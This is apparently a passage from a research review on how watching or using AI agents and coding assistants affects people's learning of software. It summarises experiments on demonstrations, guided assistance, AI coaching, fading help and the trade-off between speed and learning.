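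Later research was more favorable to demonstrations. Lewis (2008), in *The Acquisition of Procedural Skills*, compared animated demonstrations with practice in which people had to work out the procedures themselves. People who had seen demonstrations worked more efficiently in the first week, but the groups did not differ significantly in the second. Lewis and Barron saw no sign of the deficit that Palmiter had reported.

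This doesn't contradict Palmiter's result, because the comparison was with unguided practice rather than with written instructions. Lewis attributes the similar second-week results to people having practised the procedures by then, so those results show what people retain from watching and doing together. The reported statistics imply about 71 participants in three groups, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably.

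The experiments support using a demonstration to get started, especially if the alternative is trial and error, but they give less support to watching instead of practising. People who practised after each software training video did slightly better than people who only watched, both immediately and after a delay, and practice also helped them with new tasks.

### Confidence after repeated watching

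The employee may also misjudge how much they have learned. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) studied this in six experiments with 2,225 people. In three of them, participants watched a short video of someone performing a skill, either once or 20 times in a row, and the researchers compared predicted performance with actual performance. One of the three tested dart throwing, and different people made the predictions and threw the darts. In the other two, the same people did both.

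| Skill | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Doing the moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Playing a tracing game (0% to 100%) | 56% | 68% | 48% | 49% |

In all three, repeated watching raised predictions but did not reliably change performance. The tracing game is the closest to using software. Its 270 players traced a curved path on a laptop's trackpad while the cursor moved opposite to their fingers. The extra viewings raised predictions by 11 points. The 95% confidence interval for their effect on actual scores runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, so a small benefit is possible.

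Another experiment suggests why people become overconfident. Participants watched a video of someone pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. Repeated viewing made them feel they had learned more when they could see the performer's hands, but made no reliable difference when the performer was cropped out. Seeing the steps seems to make people feel they can perform them. A live view that shows an agent's every click might therefore inflate a user's confidence more than a message saying the task is done, though nobody in these experiments watched an agent.

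The results may not apply directly to office software. Watching a moonwalk doesn't give people the balance to do it, whereas anyone who can use a mouse can click "New report" once they know where it is. Watching could therefore teach more of what the employee needs. The three experiments also compared one viewing with 20 viewings of the same clip and had no group that watched nothing, so they can't show that the first viewing was useless. They tested people straight away and measured only a first attempt.

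A brief attempt may be enough to correct overconfidence. In the last experiment, people watched a juggler 20 times and rated how much they had learned. Some then held the juggling pins for a minute without throwing them, and their average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. Neither writing out the juggler's steps nor reading the pins' size and weight reliably changed the ratings. For the employee, the equivalent might be opening the expense program and trying the first screen without the agent. Asking the employee to describe what the agent did might not correct the overconfidence.

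Watching can also distort how people judge others. In a follow-up, Wald (2020) found that people who had watched a success 20 times criticised someone else's failed attempt more harshly than people who had watched it once, and that trying the skill themselves reduced the effect. A manager who has seen an agent use the expense program easily may likewise underestimate how much training a new colleague needs.

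### Doing a task and showing how to do it

Training demonstrations have one advantage over an agent at work, which is that someone made them in order to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, model the difference mathematically. An observer sees a sequence of actions $j$ and tries to infer the goal or rule $R$ behind it. If the observer assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, Bayes' rule gives the observer's belief $B$ in each rule:

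$$B(R \mid j) \propto D(j \mid R)\,p(R)$$

Here $D$ is the chance that someone simply doing the task would act this way if $R$ were the rule, and $p$ is how likely the observer thought $R$ was beforehand. The sign $\propto$ means the values are scaled to add up to 1.

A demonstrator who wants to teach chooses actions that make the observer's inference come out right. The chance $S$ of choosing a particular sequence is

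$$S(j \mid R) \propto B(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The higher $\alpha$ is, the more strongly the demonstrator favours the most revealing actions.

Suppose that all taxi receipts belong under "Local travel", but an employee thinks it equally likely that the rule covers all taxis or all travel receipts under €50. The employee then watches the agent file a €40 taxi receipt there. Both rules predict this, so the employee still gives each a 50% chance.

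The employee would learn much more from an €80 taxi receipt. If the second rule were true, the agent would file that receipt under "Local travel" only by mistake, say 5% of the time, so seeing it there would raise their confidence in the first rule to about 95%. A teacher choosing between the two receipts would pick the €80 one about 66% of the time if $\alpha$ is 1, and almost always if $\alpha$ is 10. But an agent that is just processing receipts has no reason to prefer either.

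Ho and colleagues found that people change their behaviour when they mean to teach. In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid towards one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their route. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were teaching chose the more revealing route in an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for people just doing the task.

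In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles and lost points for stepping on certain colours. Those just doing the task took efficient routes, while those teaching wandered over several safe colours and sometimes doubled back to show that these were safe. The teachers returned to a tile 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for the others, but won just as many points. A standard learning algorithm inferred the rules more accurately from the teachers' routes. The experiments didn't test whether human learners would also benefit.

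Developers build screen-operating agents to finish tasks rather than to show people how to do them. An agent may type the address of an expense form instead of opening the menu that leads to it, or use a keyboard shortcut that doesn't show on the screen. The employee then sees the form appear without learning where to find it. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants also missed Operator's actions because the screen changed so quickly, even though they could pause the recording.

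Agents take detours too, as in the runs that HANSEL's designers examined, but these are seldom instructive. A beginner watching an agent's failed search has to work out which steps to copy, whereas a teacher's detour draws attention to something the learner might otherwise miss. Slowing down the live view would make the agent's steps easier to follow but wouldn't change which steps it takes.

### A randomised test with a coding assistant

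In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects what people learn about an unfamiliar tool, Trio, which is a library of ready-made code that lets a Python program do several things at once. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, and it could see participants' code and write complete solutions. Participants had to put the code into their own files, so this was a coding assistant and not an agent operating their screen.

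The 52 participants had all programmed in Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had the assistant. Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, which the researchers told them to finish as fast as they could. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

People who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true effect could be small or very large.

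The assistant saved little time on average, with tasks taking about 23 minutes with it and 25 without (p = 0.39). Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. The assistant did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin think that people without the assistant learned more because they had to solve their own problems. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and the largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. This fits the idea of desirable difficulties. It also casts some doubt on the hope that people can hand over the work and concentrate on supervising, because supervisors especially need to be able to find and diagnose errors.

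The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
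| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The first three patterns average 69%, weighted by the number of people in each, which is about the same as the group without AI. The last three average 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so people who were already more able or more curious may have asked the better questions. The groups are also tiny. The experiment shows that access to the assistant reduced learning, but not that asking for explanations would have prevented this for the people who didn't ask.

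The patterns do help reconcile the two predictions. Someone who has the AI write a solution and then asks how it works is studying a worked example. The four people who handed over all the coding had the same kind of example on their screens but apparently learned little from it. An agent's live view likewise shows users a worked example, but they don't have to study it.

Doing the work by hand isn't enough either if it requires no thought. Nine participants pasted in the assistant's code and another nine retyped it. Those who retyped it took longer but scored about the same on the quiz. An employee who clicks wherever an agent tells them to might also learn little, even though they file the whole report themselves.

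Other experiments with chat assistants have had mixed results. In one by Contractor and Reyes, reviewed by Fan, access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was mostly among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it. Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people, found that assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people, those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in the usual way. Participants again chose how to use the AI in all of these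 experiments, but the same pattern has appeared in several settings.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code on their own to reduce learning further, because people wouldn't even have to write questions. This is plausible for screen-operating agents too, since a user can request a whole expense report in one sentence. But a graphical program displays its commands, so someone who has watched an agent may later recognise the right menu without having memorised it. Shen and Tamkin leave agents to future research. They also quizzed participants immediately after a session of about an hour, so the results don't show how much either group would have remembered a week later.

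None of the experiments described here had people watch a screen-operating agent and then tested them without it. Indirect evidence tentatively suggests that an employee who followed a run closely could probably repeat a short procedure soon afterwards. They would be more likely to struggle after a week, or with a report unlike the ones they had seen, and might not expect that difficulty. Someone who answered email while the agent worked would probably remember little of the procedure. The size of these effects is unknown, and measuring it would require testing people later, without the agent.

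### Failing to learn and losing a skill

In their discussion, Shen and Tamkin describe the lower quiz scores as an erosion of skills, but their participants had never used Trio and had no knowledge of it to lose. Participants with the assistant learned less than those without it. Detecting a loss of skill would take a different study.

Fan writes $K_0$ for what a person can do unaided at the start and $K_1$ for what they can do unaided after a period of use, so that the change is

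$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

Suppose an experienced bookkeeper's score on a test of the accounting program falls from 80 out of 100 to 65 after six months with an agent. Over the same six months, a new colleague who uses the agent goes from 10 to 30, and another who works by hand goes from 10 to 70. The colleague who used the agent improved, but by 40 points less than the one who worked by hand. A test given only at the end would put the bookkeeper far ahead of the new colleague who used the agent, but it wouldn't show that the bookkeeper's score had fallen while both colleagues' scores had risen.

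Even the bookkeeper's 15 points may not all be due to the agent. People forget procedures they rarely use, and a redesign of the program could make what they remember out of date. Comparing the bookkeeper with another who kept working by hand would help separate these effects from the agent's. A fall in output when the agent is taken away also doesn't prove that anyone has lost a skill. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which AI let non-technical consultants do data science. The consultants couldn't keep it up without the AI, but they hadn't been able to do it before either.

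The same person can be skilled in one field and a beginner in another. Most of Shen and Tamkin's participants had at least seven years of programming experience but were beginners with Trio. Fan treats a skill as formed or still forming for a particular person in a particular field, and points out that most experiments on AI and learning have used students and novices. These experiments mainly show what people fail to learn. Data from everyday use come largely from skilled workers, but record what they produce with AI, not what they could do without it. Fan concludes that existing measurements can't establish whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population.

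There is therefore weaker evidence that screen-operating agents make people lose skills than that using one could stop people from learning them. The evidence for skill loss comes from older research on automation and from programmers who say they feel they are getting rusty.

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time, so the bookkeeper might recover the skill by occasionally doing a month-end by hand. The new colleague would need teaching, and has no memory of a correct entry to compare with the agent's. Failing to learn the software may not matter for a form that someone fills in only once. It matters more for a program that the new colleague will be responsible for in a few years, when the bookkeeper has retired and the agent makes an entry that looks odd.

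## Can an agent help with the work and still teach the software?

An employee who files an expense report every month may want help that also teaches them the program. Designers of guided assistance try to offer both by showing users what to do and automating only some of the steps. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with full automation, using two assistants built for Google Sheets and for Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. AutoCopilot tried to do the whole task from a typed request, while GuidedCopilot took the user through it. Both changed the document by running scripts instead of clicking, so neither was strictly a screen-operating agent.

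### Doing the task or showing how

Suppose a user wants to colour every quantity above 40 in column C. AutoCopilot uses a language model to identify the request and its details (the column and the threshold), looks for a matching function in a prepared library, and runs it. GuidedCopilot breaks the request into steps and adds pictures of the buttons the user needs. Beside repetitive steps, such as sorting data or creating a frame, it puts a button that does the step automatically. The user decides whether to press it and can correct the details first.

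Twenty people used both assistants in both programs, in varying order, during sessions of about an hour. Nine of them often used spreadsheets, and none had used Figma. One task in Sheets was to find the five best-selling products and chart their sales by region, and one in Figma was to build a login page that led to a product page.

| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of steps completed, Sheets | 35% | 88.5% |
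| Average share of steps completed, Figma | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the completed part, Sheets | 12% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the completed part, Figma | 5% | 40% |
| People who finished the task, Sheets | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who finished the task, Figma | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Trial-and-error attempts, both programs | 192 | 89 |

About three-quarters of the attempts with AutoCopilot involved undoing its mistakes, such as colouring the whole sheet. Six people gave up on it entirely. With GuidedCopilot, only 15% of the attempts were corrections, and more than half involved customising the result, for example by resizing a shape. Sixteen of the 20 participants said GuidedCopilot helped them learn the steps better than AutoCopilot did.

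These results are weak evidence of how guided help would compare with a reliable agent. AutoCopilot needed a prepared function that matched the request, and it often failed at requests with several aims. Khurana and colleagues accepted such failures because commercial assistants made similar ones at the time. An agent from late 2026 that works through Figma's own menus doesn't need a prepared function and could probably finish most of these tasks alone. GuidedCopilot's lead in completed work would then shrink or disappear.

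The scoring may also have favoured GuidedCopilot. The researchers measured completion against the ideal steps for doing the task by hand, such as applying the sort function and then changing the colours in the chart editor. An assistant that guides people through those steps has an advantage over one that produces the same chart in another way.

The paper also has a problem with its statistics. It describes its tests as paired, meaning that they compare each person's two results. A paired test with 20 people has 19 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. The paper reports between 30.7 and 37.9, which fits a test that treats the results as coming from 40 different people. This matters less than AutoCopilot's weakness, because the differences are so large that a paired test would find them too.

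The evidence on learning is thinner. Nobody had to do a task without an assistant, either straight afterwards or later. People who have just finished a task may also feel that they learned more than people who spent the time undoing mistakes, regardless of what they later remember. The best sign of learning is that half of the participants applied what they had picked up from GuidedCopilot to later tasks, but the paper gives no matching figure for AutoCopilot. One person who started with GuidedCopilot used frames and buttons in the next Figma task, while another who started with AutoCopilot kept pasting in requests.

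A more reliable agent might teach even less than AutoCopilot did, because its users wouldn't have to work out what had gone wrong. Solving such problems may explain why the participants who worked without AI in Shen and Tamkin's study learned more.

### The users who preferred full automation

Six of the 20 participants preferred AutoCopilot, most of them men who worked in computer science. They felt that it saved time, and they were comfortable repairing a rough page template. One wanted a draft to improve and said, "I don't care about how to make shapes in Figma." A participant over 55 also preferred AutoCopilot because they had little patience for experimenting.

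These people chose an assistant that never finished a task, so more people would presumably choose one that did. Yet 11 participants said they felt dependent on AutoCopilot and doubted they could do similar tasks alone. If some of them came to prefer a better agent, they might still be right to doubt that they could work without it.

### Help that follows the user's progress

Some participants using GuidedCopilot couldn't match the pictures in the chat to the buttons on the screen, and some advanced users wanted fewer steps and more automation. Khurana and colleagues therefore designed two new features and tested them in Photoshop with ten people, six of them novices. The task was to add a moon and its reflection to a picture.

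With the first feature, users could click "Show in the interface" to play a short clip of the next step inside Photoshop. The clip started from where they were, so someone who had already resized the moon saw how to make the reflection. The second feature skipped the written instructions for steps the user had finished, and users could click to go back or jump ahead.

All ten participants found the clips easy to use and helpful for understanding the interface. Experienced users liked skipping what they had already done. Novices liked that the list advanced automatically, because this confirmed that they had completed a step. But a researcher was watching each person's screen and choosing the clips and instructions by hand, so the trial shows that people like well-timed help without showing that software can provide it. It also didn't test what participants had learned.

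### Pointing instead of clicking

A simpler form of guidance points to the right control and leaves the click to the user. With Microsoft's Copilot Vision, the user shares a window and asks how to do something. Copilot explains the next step and may show a cursor highlighting where to click. Microsoft states that Vision won't click, enter text or scroll for the user. The feature became available in the US in June 2025, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Vision on Windows with Highlights now available in US* (2025), which suggests asking Copilot to "show me how".

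Photoshop's AI Assistant can show users how to make an edit or make it for them. When someone asks it to replace a background, it lists the steps, highlights the tools they need and activates them. The user can then make the edit by hand or have the assistant do it. Adobe Research's *Do it for me, or show me how* (2026) says the team at first considered editing the most important function, but people in its user studies also cared about asking questions and getting step-by-step answers. Adobe's *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly* (2026) presents the guided option as a way to "learn along the way". Neither Adobe nor Microsoft reports a test of what users can do afterwards.

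When an agent points to the right button, people don't have to search for it, but they may also think less about what they're doing. Liu and Sra (2025) warn in *TaskLens* that too much guidance can make people follow instructions passively, much as drivers follow satellite navigation. People may learn as little from clicking a highlighted button as participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did from retyping an assistant's code. Pointing probably helps most when people know what they want to do but can't find the command.

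### What learners could do after coaching

*DigitalCoach* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of guidance on real learners. It paired 20 novices with 20 experts in one of five programs, including Excel, Figma and the 3D modelling program Blender. The novice operated the software on a shared screen while the expert gave spoken advice, drew on the screen or occasionally took control. Before and after each lesson, the novice worked alone on a related task for up to 15 minutes. In Blender, for example, the lesson was to make a doughnut and the unaided task was to make a caramel apple.

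Ten other novices took the same lessons with an AI coach, Gemini 3 Flash. It saw the screen once a second and gave advice when the learner asked, or every 20 seconds. It couldn't draw on the screen, because the researchers expected it to be bad at locating buttons precisely. The last row of the table, calculated from the averages, shows how much of the possible improvement each group achieved.

| | Human coaches | AI coach |
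|---|---|---|
| Coaching sessions | 72 | 36 |
| Lessons the learner completed | 100% | 25% |
| Average progress on the unaided task before | 33% | 13% |
| Average progress on the unaided task after | 88% | 45% |
| Share of the possible improvement | 82% | 37% |

The comparison between the coaches is rough because different people worked with each, and those who had the AI coach started with lower scores. No group practised without a coach, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from attempting a similar task beforehand. The study also had no delayed test. Even so, these learners worked without help in a real program, which nobody did in Khurana and colleagues' study.

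Chen and colleagues counted 294 occasions when the AI coach's guidance broke down. In 27% of these, it didn't explain well enough where to find a control, which pointing to the control might solve. In 41%, it misread the screen, and in 32% it repeated an instruction instead of finding out why the learner was stuck. It repeatedly told one learner to click a button that didn't exist. Three learners could copy the operations but didn't understand how or why they worked.

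Learners improved more when their coach spent more time diagnosing problems (a correlation of 0.69) and less when the coach spent more time giving direct instructions (−0.48). But these figures combine human and AI coaches. The human coaches gave fewer direct instructions and their learners improved more, so the correlations may partly reflect other differences between people and the AI. Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They suggest that coaches give direct instructions when a learner needs to find a menu item, and ask questions that prompt reflection when the work is conceptual, such as design.

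### Leaving a step to the user

Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the tension between giving people help and withholding it so that they learn, as *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) notes. One response is to let the agent do most of the work but leave an instructive step to the user.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting called Learning that teaches the user while helping with the work. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, the agent writes code until it reaches a real design decision, such as how to handle errors. It marks the place in the file and tells the user what it has built, what to write and what to consider. It then waits for the user to write the few missing lines, comments on them and continues.

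A screen-operating agent could fill in an expense report but leave the employee to choose the category for a hotel bill that includes a client dinner. This approach is nearly the reverse of GuidedCopilot, which automates trivial steps and leaves the rest to the user. The employee would also decide before seeing the agent's answer, whereas PISTA, the Excel agent, acts first and lets users correct it. The employee would practise applying the company's rules, but might still not know where to find the form. Anthropic's documentation doesn't report a test on learners.

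### Withdrawing help as skill grows

An assistant can also give less help over time, which teachers call fading. For the employee's first expense report, it might point out and explain every control. For the second, it might only name the next step, and by the fourth it might stay silent unless the employee asked a question or made a mistake. The employee would start with a worked example and then practice.

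The human coaches in Chen and colleagues' study did something similar within a lesson, as their remarks became shorter over time. When six AI models generated advice for the same lessons, their remarks started out longer and didn't become shorter. The models also gave more direct instructions and fewer explanations than the human coaches, and describing good coaching methods to them hardly changed this.

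In *TaskLens*, a language model uses a description of a Blender task to divide it into stages, selects the tools for each stage and writes the code for a small panel with only those tools. The user starts at a basic level and decides when to switch to an intermediate or advanced one, which adds more tools. Each button has a short explanation and a label giving its shortcut or its place in Blender's menus, so that users can eventually work without the panel.

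Liu and Sra randomly assigned 32 beginners to do one of two tasks with either the panel or ordinary Blender. Everyone finished. Preparing a cube's surface for a texture took an average of 12.7 minutes with the panel and 15.1 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Animating a walking figure took 20.4 minutes with the panel and 25.0 without it, a significant difference. Those who had the panel came to rely less on the tutorial videos and explored tools that the videos didn't mention. They also reported learning more, but the study didn't then have them use Blender without the panel, so it doesn't show whether the labels achieved their purpose.

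### Knowing when someone needs help

An assistant that gradually reduces its help has to recognise when someone is stuck. This is difficult because a user who undoes an edit five times may be confused or may be carefully refining their work. Letting users choose the level of help avoids this problem.

In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models make this judgement. They collected 120 screen recordings of novices thinking aloud as they worked in ten programs, including Photoshop and Excel. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the commentary to draft labels for what each novice was doing, what they wanted and whether they needed help, and human reviewers then checked the labels. Eight models had to work out the same things from still frames of short segments, without the sound.

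The best model correctly identified what the person was doing 45% of the time, choosing from nine possibilities such as exploring, debugging and feeling frustrated. Models often mistook frustration for purposeful work. The best score for choosing the right kind of help from four options was 55%.

The best score for deciding whether someone needed help was 70%, barely above the 66% that saying yes every time would have scored. The models also made very different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 78% of the cases where people needed help, but the reported figures imply that it also flagged about 46% of the cases where they didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 9% of the cases where people needed help and about 2% of the others. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was fairly similar, with a $d'$ of about 0.9 for Gemini and 0.6 for Claude. The main difference was in the criterion, the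 threshold for saying that help was needed, which was about −0.3 for Gemini and 1.7 for Claude. An assistant built on Gemini would often interrupt people who were doing fine, while one built on Claude would fail to offer help to most users who were struggling.

Models did much better when the researchers told them what the person was doing and trying to achieve. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in deciding whether someone needed help rose from 50% to 88%, and the best score for choosing the kind of help rose to 83%. Some of this information makes the answer easy to guess, because someone who is frustrated probably needs help. The results still suggest that an assistant could do better by asking users about their goal than by guessing from the screen.

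All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well be better. But the AI coach in *DigitalCoach*, a newer model, still misread screens during live lessons. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the labels, which may have helped that model in the test.

### Turning a finished run into a lesson

If an employee needs a report immediately, the agent could finish it first and teach afterwards, but usually the user gets only the result. For example, when someone switches from Photoshop's simplified AI editor to the full editor, the program adds the AI's latest output as a new layer, according to Adobe's *Use AI Assisted Editor*. The layer shows what changed but not how to make the change by hand.

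Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Task to Tutorial*, describe a Microsoft system that turns an agent's work in Excel into a lesson:

1. The system makes a vague request specific and matches it to a sample workbook. "Sort the data" might become "sort the data by age in ascending order".
2. An agent does the task in Excel. At each step, it records a screenshot, its reasoning, its action and the part of the screen it used. If it takes a shortcut through Excel's programming interface, the system reconstructs the equivalent clicks.
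3. A language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the system discards failed runs.
4. The system removes repeated steps and those that changed nothing, and draws a red box around each control. It then writes an explanation of each step and produces an illustrated document and a narrated video.

A tutorial can address part of the difference between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. It leaves out the agent's detours and shows the menus that a shortcut would have hidden. An employee could get the finished report today and use the tutorial to file the next one by hand.

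The agent succeeded in only 39.6% of 1,559 Excel tasks. That rate is acceptable for a help library, which can leave out the failures, but less so for an employee who needs a lesson about one particular report. The judge may also have passed some failed runs, since it agreed with human evaluators on 90.5% of a sample of 200. If half of the disagreements were failures that it had passed, about one in eight of the runs it kept would be wrong, and a learner who copied one would practise a mistake.

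Ten people with varying experience of Excel rated the system's tutorials for 50 tasks, and the average score on every measure was above 4 out of 5. Several found them more detailed and easier to follow than tutorials by experts, which often skipped steps. Microsoft has since used the system to produce about 1,400 Excel help articles, and Xie and colleagues report that user engagement was 9% higher than with earlier articles written by people. They didn't test whether people could do the tasks after reading the tutorials.

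### Choosing between speed and learning

Learning a program takes time, which some users will never get back. A simple rule is that learning saves time overall if

$$n \times q \times s > e$$

where $n$ is how often the user will need to do the task in future, $q$ is the share of those occasions when the agent is unavailable or fails, $s$ is the time that the skill then saves, and $e$ is the extra time needed to learn it. Suppose an employee will file 36 monthly reports, the agent will fail on 10% of them, and knowing the program will save 20 minutes each time. The skill saves 72 minutes, so it is worth spending 50 extra minutes to learn it. If the agent fails on only 5% of the reports, the skill saves 36 minutes and isn't worth it. For a form that someone files once a year for three years, a 10% failure rate makes the skill worth six minutes.

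By this rule, the professional who didn't care about shapes in Figma may have been right. But users may underestimate $q$ because they can count only the failures they notice. The rule also leaves out the enjoyment of being good at something and the value of a skill in a future job.

Users usually know best how often they will need a program and whether they want to learn it, which is a good reason to let them choose. But they may not choose well from one task to the next. Letting the agent file the monthly report is quicker every time, so the employee may never learn the program, even if they meant to. Photoshop's assistant offers the choice with every edit. Claude Code's Learning setting stays on for a project until the user changes it, which may better suit someone who wants to learn, because they don't have to resist the faster option every time.

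An employer may choose differently from an employee. A manager who needs this month's accounts may prefer full automation. But if a new bookkeeper will later have to catch the agent's mistakes, the employer has its own reason to pay for the slower method. It would be harder to justify making someone learn the program just because the designer thinks people should.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues for designing assistants around people's long-term abilities. In its experiments, people who had used an AI assistant for only 10 to 15 minutes did worse on their own and gave up more readily, particularly if they had used it to get direct answers. The experiments didn't involve learning software, but they suggest that direct answers are a poor default for someone who wants to learn. They give little reason to withhold direct answers from people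 who aren't trying to learn.

Automation lets some disabled people use software that they otherwise couldn't use, or could use only with great effort, so making them do the steps themselves could exclude them. Blind participants in *Are We There Yet?* (2026) wanted to hand over tedious or technically demanding jobs, such as formatting and setting up their screen readers. But they also wanted agents to explain how a program is organised, and one hoped to "learn to do it myself the next time".

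*From Struggle to Success* (2026), a study of guidance for people who use screen readers, describes a participant who did an Excel task through a coding agent without opening Excel. The agent accidentally turned the workbook into an empty file. The study cites this as a reason to keep step-by-step guidance available as a safeguard. Such guidance has to suit the person using it. Highlighting a button doesn't help someone who can't see the screen, and the participants in *Are We There Yet?* asked for steps that work with a screen reader.
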